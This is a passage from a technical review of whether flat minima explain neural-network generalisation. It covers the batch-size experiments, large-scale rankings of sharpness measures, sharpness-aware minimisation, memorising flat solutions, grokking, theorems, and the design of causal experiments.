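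Opazo also found an error in the robustness guarantee that Walter and colleagues derived from the proxy. The guarantee leaves out the gradients of individual examples, which need not be zero at a minimum of the training loss, even though their average is. For instance, if three training examples are at x = 1, two with label 1 and one with label 0, the best classifier gives label 1 a probability of 2/3 and the three gradients cancel. Moving one of the label-1 examples to x = 0.99 raises its loss by 0.00232, but the guarantee allows an increase of at most 0.000011. Opazo's corrected version includes the missing gradient term, but it covers changes to the features and not directly to the inputs.

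### Weakness instead of flatness

*Are Flat Minima an Illusion?* (2026) argues that flatness can't be the cause of anything, because rescaling can raise the Hessian a hundredfold without changing any prediction. It claims that the real cause of good generalisation is the learned function's weakness, which is roughly the number of ways of filling in further details that are compatible with the function.

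Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, defines weakness formally, using a vocabulary of facts. A statement is any set of these facts that can all be true together, and a completion of a statement is any statement that contains it. The weakness of a statement is its number of completions. Suppose the vocabulary consists of "round", "red", "small" and "large blue square". The statement {round} has four completions: itself, {round, red}, {round, small} and {round, red, small}. The statement {large blue square} has only one, itself. The two are equally short, but {round} is weaker because it rules out less. The statement {round, red} is longer than {large blue square} but still weaker, because it has two completions.

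A learner that follows this principle picks the weakest rule that gets the training examples right. Bennett cites proofs that this maximises the chance of generalising if every task the vocabulary can express is equally likely. Bennett also cites experiments in which choosing weak rules over short ones raised the rate of generalisation by 110–500%.

Rescaling a network's layers doesn't change what the network does, so it doesn't change its weakness. But weakness also depends on the vocabulary. If we removed "red" and "small" from the list, {round} would have one completion, the same as {large blue square}. A neural network doesn't come with a vocabulary, so someone has to choose one, much as they have to choose coordinates to measure flatness. The assumption that all tasks are equally likely is also a prior, and real problems may not follow it.

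The evidence comes from 100 networks with the same architecture and training method. On MNIST, generalisation correlated with weakness (+0.374) and sharpness (−0.226), but not detectably with simplicity. On Fashion-MNIST, it correlated with weakness at +0.384.

These results are too weak to establish the paper's conclusion. The correlation of 0.374 with weakness corresponds to about 14% of the variation in generalisation. The negative correlation with sharpness means that sharper networks generalised worse, as the flat minima hypothesis predicts. With 100 networks, the 95% confidence intervals for the correlations are about 0.19 to 0.53 for weakness and 0.03 to 0.40 for sharpness, ignoring the sign. These overlap heavily, so the experiment doesn't clearly establish that weakness is the better predictor on MNIST, let alone that it causes better generalisation. The similar result on Fashion-MNIST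 suggests that the correlation with weakness is real.

The paper also argues that something whose predictive power depends on the amount of data is a confounder, not a cause. Its evidence is that on MNIST, a test-accuracy advantage linked to batch size fell from 1.6% with 2,000 training examples to 0.02% with 60,000. The conclusion doesn't follow, because any preference among solutions matters less with enough data, when the examples rule out most of the bad ones. If the benefit shrank in proportion to 1/n, as the terms in the counting bound do, that alone would reduce 1.6% to about 0.05%. The results of Fan and colleagues likewise imply that comparing flatness makes sense only for a fixed training set.

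Sharpness can influence which function training arrives at, so flatness can have an effect even though sharpness has no further effect on test error once the function is fixed. If the training example in the small network has a target output of k at input 1, the largest eigenvalue at the minimum is a² + b², which is at least 2k however we rescale the layers. With a step size of 0.03, gradient descent therefore can't settle on any such function with a slope above about 33.

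## Does flatness predict good generalisation, and does seeking it help?

If flatness matters, it does so by affecting which function training finds. Researchers can look for this effect by training many networks and checking whether the flatter ones do better on new data, or by changing the training method so that it seeks or avoids flat minima.

### Small and large batches

Modern interest in flatness began when Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) compared batch sizes in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches containing a tenth of the training set, five times each. To measure sharpness, they searched for the highest training loss they could reach by moving each parameter θᵢ by at most 0.001(|θᵢ| + 1). They then divided the rise in loss by one plus the loss at the minimum and multiplied by 100.

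| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
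| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

Large batches gave sharper minima and lower test accuracy in all six cases, but a larger increase in sharpness didn't always come with a larger drop in accuracy. Sharpness rose 167-fold on MNIST, where accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, but only ninefold in the shallow network on CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell by 3.1 points. When Keskar and colleagues tried remedies for large-batch training, such as data augmentation, the gap in accuracy narrowed but the minima stayed relatively sharp.

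Changing the batch size affects more than sharpness. On CIFAR-10, one pass through the 50,000 images takes 196 updates with batches of 256 but only 10 with batches of 5,000. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that later experiments traced the generalisation gap to this shortage of updates and closed it completely by adjusting the number of updates. On ImageNet, batches of up to 8,192 images did not reduce accuracy once the step size grew in proportion to the batch. *Train longer, generalize better* mentions that small-batch training also ends further from its starting parameters. These results don't refute the flat minima hypothesis, since larger steps also rule out sharp minima. But an experiment that varies only the batch size can't separate the effect of flatness from the effects of the other things that change with it.

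### Ranking thousands of networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested how well more than 40 measures ranked networks by generalisation gap. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 using every combination of three values for each of seven settings, including batch size, step size, depth, width and weight decay, which gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. They stopped training each one when its cross-entropy loss reached about 0.01. Repeated runs and a second dataset brought the total to over 10,000 networks.

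They scored the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of networks that a measure puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one 0 and a reversed one −1. They also calculated the correlation among networks that differed in only one setting, then averaged the results over the seven settings. A measure that merely detects one influential setting scores low on this average. For example, a measure that identified a network's depth perfectly and was otherwise random would score 0.362 on the first correlation but only 0.11 on the average.

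| Measure | All networks together | One setting changed at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness in the worst direction, relative to parameter size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Sharpness in random directions, relative to parameter size | 0.365 | 0.315 |
| Path norm (products of weights along every route through the network) | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Inverse of the output margin | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
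| Bound based on how far each layer can stretch its input | −0.537 | −0.434 |

The best measure in the table is the inverse of the largest relative change in the parameters that keeps the training error below 10%. It put 74% of pairs in the right order, compared with 56% for the output margin. On this evidence flatness is a much better predictor than the margin, but the comparison puts margins at a disadvantage because all the networks had nearly the same cross-entropy loss, which limits how much their output margins could differ. Jiang and colleagues also didn't measure input margins, which matter more for the analogy with support vector machines.

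Sharpness predicted generalisation better when some settings varied than when others did. The correlation for the best measure was 0.824 when only the depth varied and 0.762 when only the step size varied, but 0.148 when only the dropout rate varied. (Dropout switches off random units during training.) Jiang and colleagues warn that a setting could change both sharpness and generalisation without either affecting the other.

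Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging. They argue that a theory of generalisation should hold wherever it is meant to apply, so its worst failure is more informative than its average performance. They compared 24 measures on pairs of settings that differed in one respect, such as a depth of 4 layers against 5. The comparison used CIFAR-10 and SVHN and covered more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments. Every measure had at least one pair of settings for which it always predicted the wrong direction of change in generalisation.

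This is a strict standard, because a measure that works for 99% of the pairs of settings still fails it. Dziugaite and colleagues also report less extreme results. Some PAC-Bayes measures of flatness did well on average, and one predicted the effect of going from 3 to 4 layers but failed completely from 4 to 5. Almost all of its failures with depth came from CIFAR-10, where the small networks overfitted badly. There was little to predict for width, because the generalisation gap differed by more than the noise between runs in only 328 of the 4,000 pairs of settings that differed in width.

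*Position* later found a different kind of failure. A PAC-Bayes measure that compares the length of the weights with the noise they tolerate was fairly stable when the training method changed. But for a ResNet-50 it gave nearly identical values on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the test errors differed widely and fell at different rates as the training set grew. A bound based on the probability that random parameters fit the training set ranked the three datasets correctly. The path norm, one of the better measures in the earlier comparison, fell from about 10⁵ to 10⁻¹ when Adam replaced SGD at the same step size, although the test error changed little.

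### Larger models

These comparisons used small convolutional networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the test in 2023 on larger models, using adaptive sharpness so that rescaling layers could not distort the results. They found support for neither the hypothesis that sharpness correlates strongly with test error nor the weaker one that the flattest models do well even if some sharp ones do too.

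The first group was 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different amounts of weight decay, data augmentation and dropout. Their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, but the correlation between error and sharpness was close to zero or negative. The second group was 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions, most of them trained further on ImageNet. Sharpness didn't identify the best ones on ordinary test images, and the flatter models consistently did worse on altered kinds of image, such as sketches. The third group was 50 copies of the language model BERT, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and differing only in their random seeds. The correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a set of unusual sentences where error rates ranged from 45% to 95%.

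The ImageNet models hadn't fitted their training data completely, so their sharpness partly reflected the slope of the loss rather than its curvature. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets with the same data augmentation, sharpness and test error correlated strongly. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was weak (0.30 and −0.36). For the transformers, the correlation was as low as −0.68 with one version of the sharpness measure.

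A correlation can hold within every group and reverse when the groups are combined. Suppose two networks trained without data augmentation have sharpness 1 and 2 and test errors of 8% and 9%, and two trained with it have sharpness 3 and 4 and test errors of 4% and 5%. Within each pair the flatter network is better, but Kendall's rank correlation between sharpness and test error over all four is −0.33, because augmentation raises sharpness and lowers error. In data like these, flatness is a poor guide for choosing between training methods, though it still identifies the better network within each method.

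In the CIFAR-10 networks, larger step sizes led to flatter solutions. Large steps often help a network trained from scratch, but they can destroy useful features in a pretrained model. This may be why the flatter versions of CLIP performed worse on unusual images.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also give a simple example in which the right measure of sharpness depends on the data. A linear model has coefficients βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, and training adjusts u and v. With suitable scaling, the average-case sharpness of a solution is the sum of the |βᵢ|, and the worst-case sharpness is the largest |βᵢ|. The solution β = (3, 0, 0, 0) is therefore flatter on average than β = (1, 1, 1, 1), with a sharpness of 3 against 4, but sharper in the worst direction, with 3 against 1. The average-case measure is the better guide if only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case measure is better if they all matter equally.

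More recent results are also mixed. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, derived an exact formula for the relative flatness of a convolutional layer when the network averages that layer's outputs over the image before classifying it. They found a strong correlation between this measure and the generalisation gap across families of convolutional networks, the type of model in which the early studies had also found one.

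### Sharpness-aware minimisation

A correlation leaves open whether making a network flatter would improve it. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced the best-known method for trying, SAM, which lowers the training loss and its sharpness together. Each update has two stages. SAM first finds the direction in which the loss rises fastest and moves a distance ρ that way:

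ε = ρ ∇L(θ) / ‖∇L(θ)‖

It then computes the gradient at this worse point and applies it to the original parameters:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ + ε)

The update therefore lowers the loss at approximately the worst nearby point. Each update needs two gradients, so it takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary step.

In the network a·max(0, bx) from before, with loss 0.5(ab − 1)², the output for x = 1 is 1.2 at a = 2 and b = 0.6, and the gradient is (0.12, 0.4). With ρ = 0.1, SAM climbs to about (2.029, 0.696), where the gradient is (0.286, 0.835). It then goes back to (2, 0.6) and subtracts 0.1, the step size, times this second gradient. This takes it to (1.971, 0.517), where the output is 1.02. An ordinary gradient step would have led to (1.988, 0.56), with an output of 1.11.

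Over many steps SAM also shrinks the difference a² − b², which gradient descent with very small steps leaves unchanged. SAM therefore drifts along the curve ab = 1 towards a = b = 1, the flattest point on it. Every point on that curve gives the same function, so this gain in flatness does not change test accuracy. In a real network, too, some of the flatness SAM gains may come from moving between equivalent parameter settings.

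SAM often improves image classifiers. It did so in short CIFAR-10 runs by Morosini and colleagues (2026), although Fan and colleagues (2025) found only modest gains. It has worked less well on language models because there it can lower sharpness mainly by changing the statistics of the output scores, instead of by learning a better function.

### Flattest solutions that memorise

In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) asked whether SAM's success is evidence that flatness helps generalisation. They chose a problem simple enough to work out the lowest possible sharpness. Each input is a list of 30 numbers, each +1 or −1, and its label is the product of the first two, so the other 28 are irrelevant. They compared four designs of two-layer ReLU network, trained on 100 examples under squared loss.

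| Two-layer network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Do networks trained with SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| Bias terms in the hidden layer | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A bias term is a constant added to the input of a hidden unit, so that the unit can switch on at any threshold. With bias terms, a network can memorise the training set without any loss of flatness. The inputs are corners of a 30-dimensional cube, and a plane can separate any one corner from all the others. Each training example can therefore have its own hidden unit that is active only for that example. The network then outputs the right label for the 100 training examples and zero for the other billion or so inputs.

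A short calculation shows why this network is as flat as possible. Write the bias as an extra input that always equals 1, so every input has length √31, or about 5.57. Suppose one hidden unit is active for an example, with value h and output weight v, so that vh equals the label and |vh| = 1. The squared length of the gradient of the output is then

h² + 31v² ≥ 2 × 5.57 × |vh| = 11.1

with equality when h = 5.57|v|. The same lower limit applies when several units are active. When the network fits the data exactly, the trace of the Hessian is twice the average of this quantity over the examples, so it can't be below about 22.3. The memorising network reaches that limit. So does a network with four hidden units, one for each combination of the first two numbers, which gives the right answer for every input. Sharpness can't tell the two apart.

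Without bias terms this construction fails. The boundary of every hidden unit then passes through the centre of the cube, with equal numbers of corners on either side, so no unit can isolate one example. Wen and colleagues prove that all the flattest solutions generalise in this case. For n examples with d coordinates, once n is at least of order d log d, their test loss is at most of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes squared loss, this distribution of inputs and labels, and an exact fit with the lowest possible trace. The proof for batch normalisation also requires the training set to contain a rich enough set of combinations.

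The experiments used SAM with one example per batch. This version targets the trace of the Hessian, because the Hessian for a single perfectly fitted example has only one nonzero eigenvalue, which therefore equals the trace. In networks with bias terms, SAM found much flatter solutions than gradient descent with weight decay, but these flatter solutions did much worse on new data, and their test performance declined after 4,000 passes through the data. With layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden values of each example to a standard length, memorising solutions are again among the flattest, but SAM found networks that generalised almost perfectly.

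So seeking flatness can do harm, and where SAM helps, low sharpness alone can't be the reason. Something about the path SAM takes must favour the good flat solution over the bad one, and Wen and colleagues don't know what it is. Their networks are tiny and the task is artificial, so the harm may not carry over to practice. But a single case like the layer-normalisation result is enough to show that low sharpness doesn't guarantee good generalisation.

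### Better networks at sharper minima

Mason-Williams found that SAM doesn't reliably lead to flatter minima in larger networks. The experiments compared ResNet, VGG and vision transformer models with and without weight decay, data augmentation and SAM, starting each comparison from the same random seeds. Two of the three sharpness measures, relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm, aren't affected by rescaling between layers. The regularised networks, including those trained with SAM, were often at sharper minima, and they often had better accuracy, better-calibrated confidence and more resistance to image corruption.

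The relation between flatness and generalisation also depended on how the networks were trained. Among 240 ResNet-18 and VGG-19 solutions on CIFAR-10, flatness correlated strongly with a small generalisation gap when training used no regularisation, but not when it used both augmentation and SAM. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw the same reversal between groups of networks.

Confidence may explain part of the result, because extreme confidence makes the last layer look flatter under cross-entropy. Augmentation and weight decay keep a network from becoming that confident about its training images, so they can make its minimum look sharper without making the function more complicated.

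In a second experiment, Mason-Williams moved the two classes of an artificial dataset closer together, so that the correct boundary had to pass closer to the points. The networks still generalised perfectly, but their minima became sharper. This supports the link between flatness and margins but counts against the step from flatness to good generalisation, because the correct solution has a narrow margin and is sharp if the true classes lie close together.

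### Grokking

In most training runs, training and test accuracy rise together, so it is hard to tell which changes in the network accompany generalisation and which accompany fitting. Grokking, where test accuracy rises only long after the network has memorised its training data, separates the two in time. The training set stays the same throughout, so differences in the amount of data can't explain any change in flatness.

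Two studies from 2025 reached opposite conclusions. Han and colleagues tracked relative flatness and neural collapse, in which the features of all the examples in a class gather around a single point. Both appeared at about the time the network began to generalise. According to Taleghani and colleagues' summary of the work, only relative flatness consistently predicted generalisation. Pushing networks away from flat solutions delayed generalisation considerably, while interfering with neural collapse did not. Fan and colleagues measured basin volume during grokking on arithmetic modulo 97 and found that the network moved steadily from a flat minimum to a sharp one.

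Relative flatness covers the weights of one layer, usually the last, while basin volume covers all the parameters, so one can improve while the other gets worse. Suppose a network has 100,000 parameters, with 10,000 of them in the last layer. If the basin becomes twice as wide along the last layer's parameters and 10% narrower along the others, the last layer is flatter. But the volume changes by a factor of 2^10,000 × 0.9^90,000, so it shrinks by about 1,100 orders of magnitude.

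This would fit a plausible account of grokking, in which the earlier layers learn precise features that let the last layer solve the task with less precision. It is only a possibility, and checking it would require both measures on the same run. The training losses also matter, because Fan and colleagues measured each basin up to a training loss of 0.01. A network already close to that limit has less room for its loss to rise than one with a loss near zero.

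Only Han and colleagues changed flatness deliberately, so their design is more informative. But Opazo later found a flaw in the penalty they used, so the delay might come from the penalty interfering with training in general. Repeating the grokking experiment with Opazo's corrected penalty would help settle this.

### What theorems say about the flattest solutions

Theorems can avoid the confounding found in experiments, but they require strong assumptions. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* shows, without assuming an exact fit to the training data, that flat two-layer ReLU networks need exponentially more data as the input dimension grows. Its lower bounds show that a better analysis can't remove this dependence. Solutions with small weights don't need exponentially more data.

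The bad solutions behind the lower bound have hidden units with large weights that are active for very few inputs, which the paper calls "neural shattering". The trace averages over the training examples, so a unit that is active for one example in 10,000 adds only a ten-thousandth of its squared gradient. Its gradient can therefore be 100 times larger than that of an always-active unit for the same contribution to the trace. In many dimensions, an enormous number of such units can fit near the edge of the data, each covering its own small region. The memorising network of Wen and colleagues is an extreme case, with one unit for each example. Unlike flatness, weight decay prevents this, because it penalises large weights however rarely the unit is active.

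Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, reach a more favourable conclusion about "multi-index models", in which the label depends on only a few directions in the input space. For example, the input x may have 100 coordinates, but the label y = max(0, p·x) + max(0, q·x) depends only on two fixed directions, p and q. They train a two-layer network with squared loss and define flatness by the trace of the Hessian. They compare only the flattest version of each network to address the objection from rescaling.

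For ReLU units, that version is easy to find. Suppose a hidden unit has an inner weight vector of length one and an output weight a, and the inputs are d independent standard Gaussian numbers. Averaged over inputs, the squared gradient is about a²d/2 for the inner weights and 1/2 for the output weight. Multiplying the inner weights by c and dividing the output weight by c changes the sum of these two terms to a²d/(2c²) + c²/2, whose lowest value is |a|√d. After the best rescaling, the sharpness of the whole network is therefore roughly √d times the sum of |a| over its hidden units.

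Vardhan and colleagues then prove that solutions whose inner weights point away from the directions that determine the label fit the training data but predict badly. With ReLU units, the sharpness of these solutions is at least about √n times the lowest possible, where n is the number of examples (√n is about 22 for 500 examples). They also prove that solutions whose sharpness is within a constant factor of the lowest have a test loss that falls towards the lowest achievable as n grows.

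The second result needs a long list of assumptions:

- The inputs are Gaussian, and n is equal to the number of input coordinates.
- The network has no bias terms and at least 2n hidden units, with an activation such as the ReLU or the square.
- The network fits every training example exactly.
- A two-layer network with bounded output weights can reproduce the true function almost perfectly.
- The labels contain almost no noise.

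The last condition allows very little noise. With n examples and m hidden units, the noise can have a standard deviation of at most about n^(−ε)/√(mn). For 500 examples and 5,000 units, that is below 0.0006 when the labels have a typical size of 1. The guaranteed test loss then shrinks at most as fast as n^(−ε), so with ε = 0.1, halving it takes about a thousand times as many examples.

In experiments with 100 input coordinates, Vardhan and colleagues fixed the inner weights at random and computed the flattest output weights that fitted the data. Flatter networks predicted better when the label was a sum of several functions that each depended on a single direction. This did not hold for one ReLU model with a single direction, where the hidden units were too similar to meet the theorem's conditions. It also did not hold when the label depended on 50 directions, as expected from the theory.

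They argue that Wen and colleagues' counterexample relies on inputs at the corners of a cube and doesn't arise with Gaussian inputs. That seems wrong for networks with bias terms, which they say their results also cover. A Gaussian input with 100 coordinates has a length of about 10, while any other input typically extends only about 1 unit in the same direction, and very rarely more than 5. A hidden unit with a bias can therefore be active for one training example and for practically no other input. A network with one such unit for each example fits the training set, outputs zero almost everywhere else and, by the calculation above, is as flat as any solution can be.

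The two results are compatible for a different reason. Vardhan and colleagues list as a limitation that each of their theorems holds with high probability for a single network, and that they haven't extended it to all networks at once. In effect, the inner weights have to be chosen without looking at the training examples, much as the code has to be chosen before seeing the data in the description-length argument. The memorising network doesn't meet this condition, but neither does any network whose hidden layer has been trained. Vardhan and colleagues also offer no training method guaranteed to reach the flattest solutions.

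### What would show that flatness is a cause

The most direct experiment would change a network's flatness and nothing else. Rescaling the layers does this, and the test error stays the same. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that support vector machines have a similar feature. The length of the weight vector w found in training gives a valid bound on the error, but lengthening w afterwards changes no prediction. The length results from the data and the training rule, and it can be informative about the error without causing it.

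A useful experiment therefore has to intervene during training and compare the resulting functions. Zhang and colleagues rescaled networks in the middle of training, which abruptly changed their sharpness, and found that it soon returned to a typical value as training continued. The remaining step is to train many pairs of networks, one rescaled and one not, with the same data and random seed within each pair, and test whether rescaling changes the final test accuracy.

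Even then, the result would be hard to attribute to flatness alone. As with normalised layers, a matching change to each layer's step size would cancel the rescaling, so any effect must come from the combination of curvature and step size. An experiment that changes curvature while keeping one step size for all layers also changes how fast the layers learn relative to each other.

The other option is to add a pressure towards flatness, as SAM does, or away from it. The comparison run should use the same number of gradient computations and a disturbance of the same size in a random direction, so that extra work or noise can't explain the difference. Both groups should finish with the same training loss and similar confidence, and the flatness measure should not change when the predictions don't. Steadily flatter networks and steadily better test accuracy across several strengths of pressure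 would be much stronger evidence than a correlation. A null result would be harder to interpret because, as Jiang and colleagues note, ordinary training may already tend to produce the same property, and experimenters can't simply switch that tendency off.

Whether to equalise the two groups' input margins depends on which argument for flatness the experiment is meant to test. If flat minima help because they widen the input margin, equalising the margins would remove the benefit even though flatness had caused it. The experiment should first let the margins vary, to find the total effect of flatness. A second version should hold them equal. If the benefit then disappeared, wider margins would be the likely reason that flatness helped. If it remained, something else would have to explain it.
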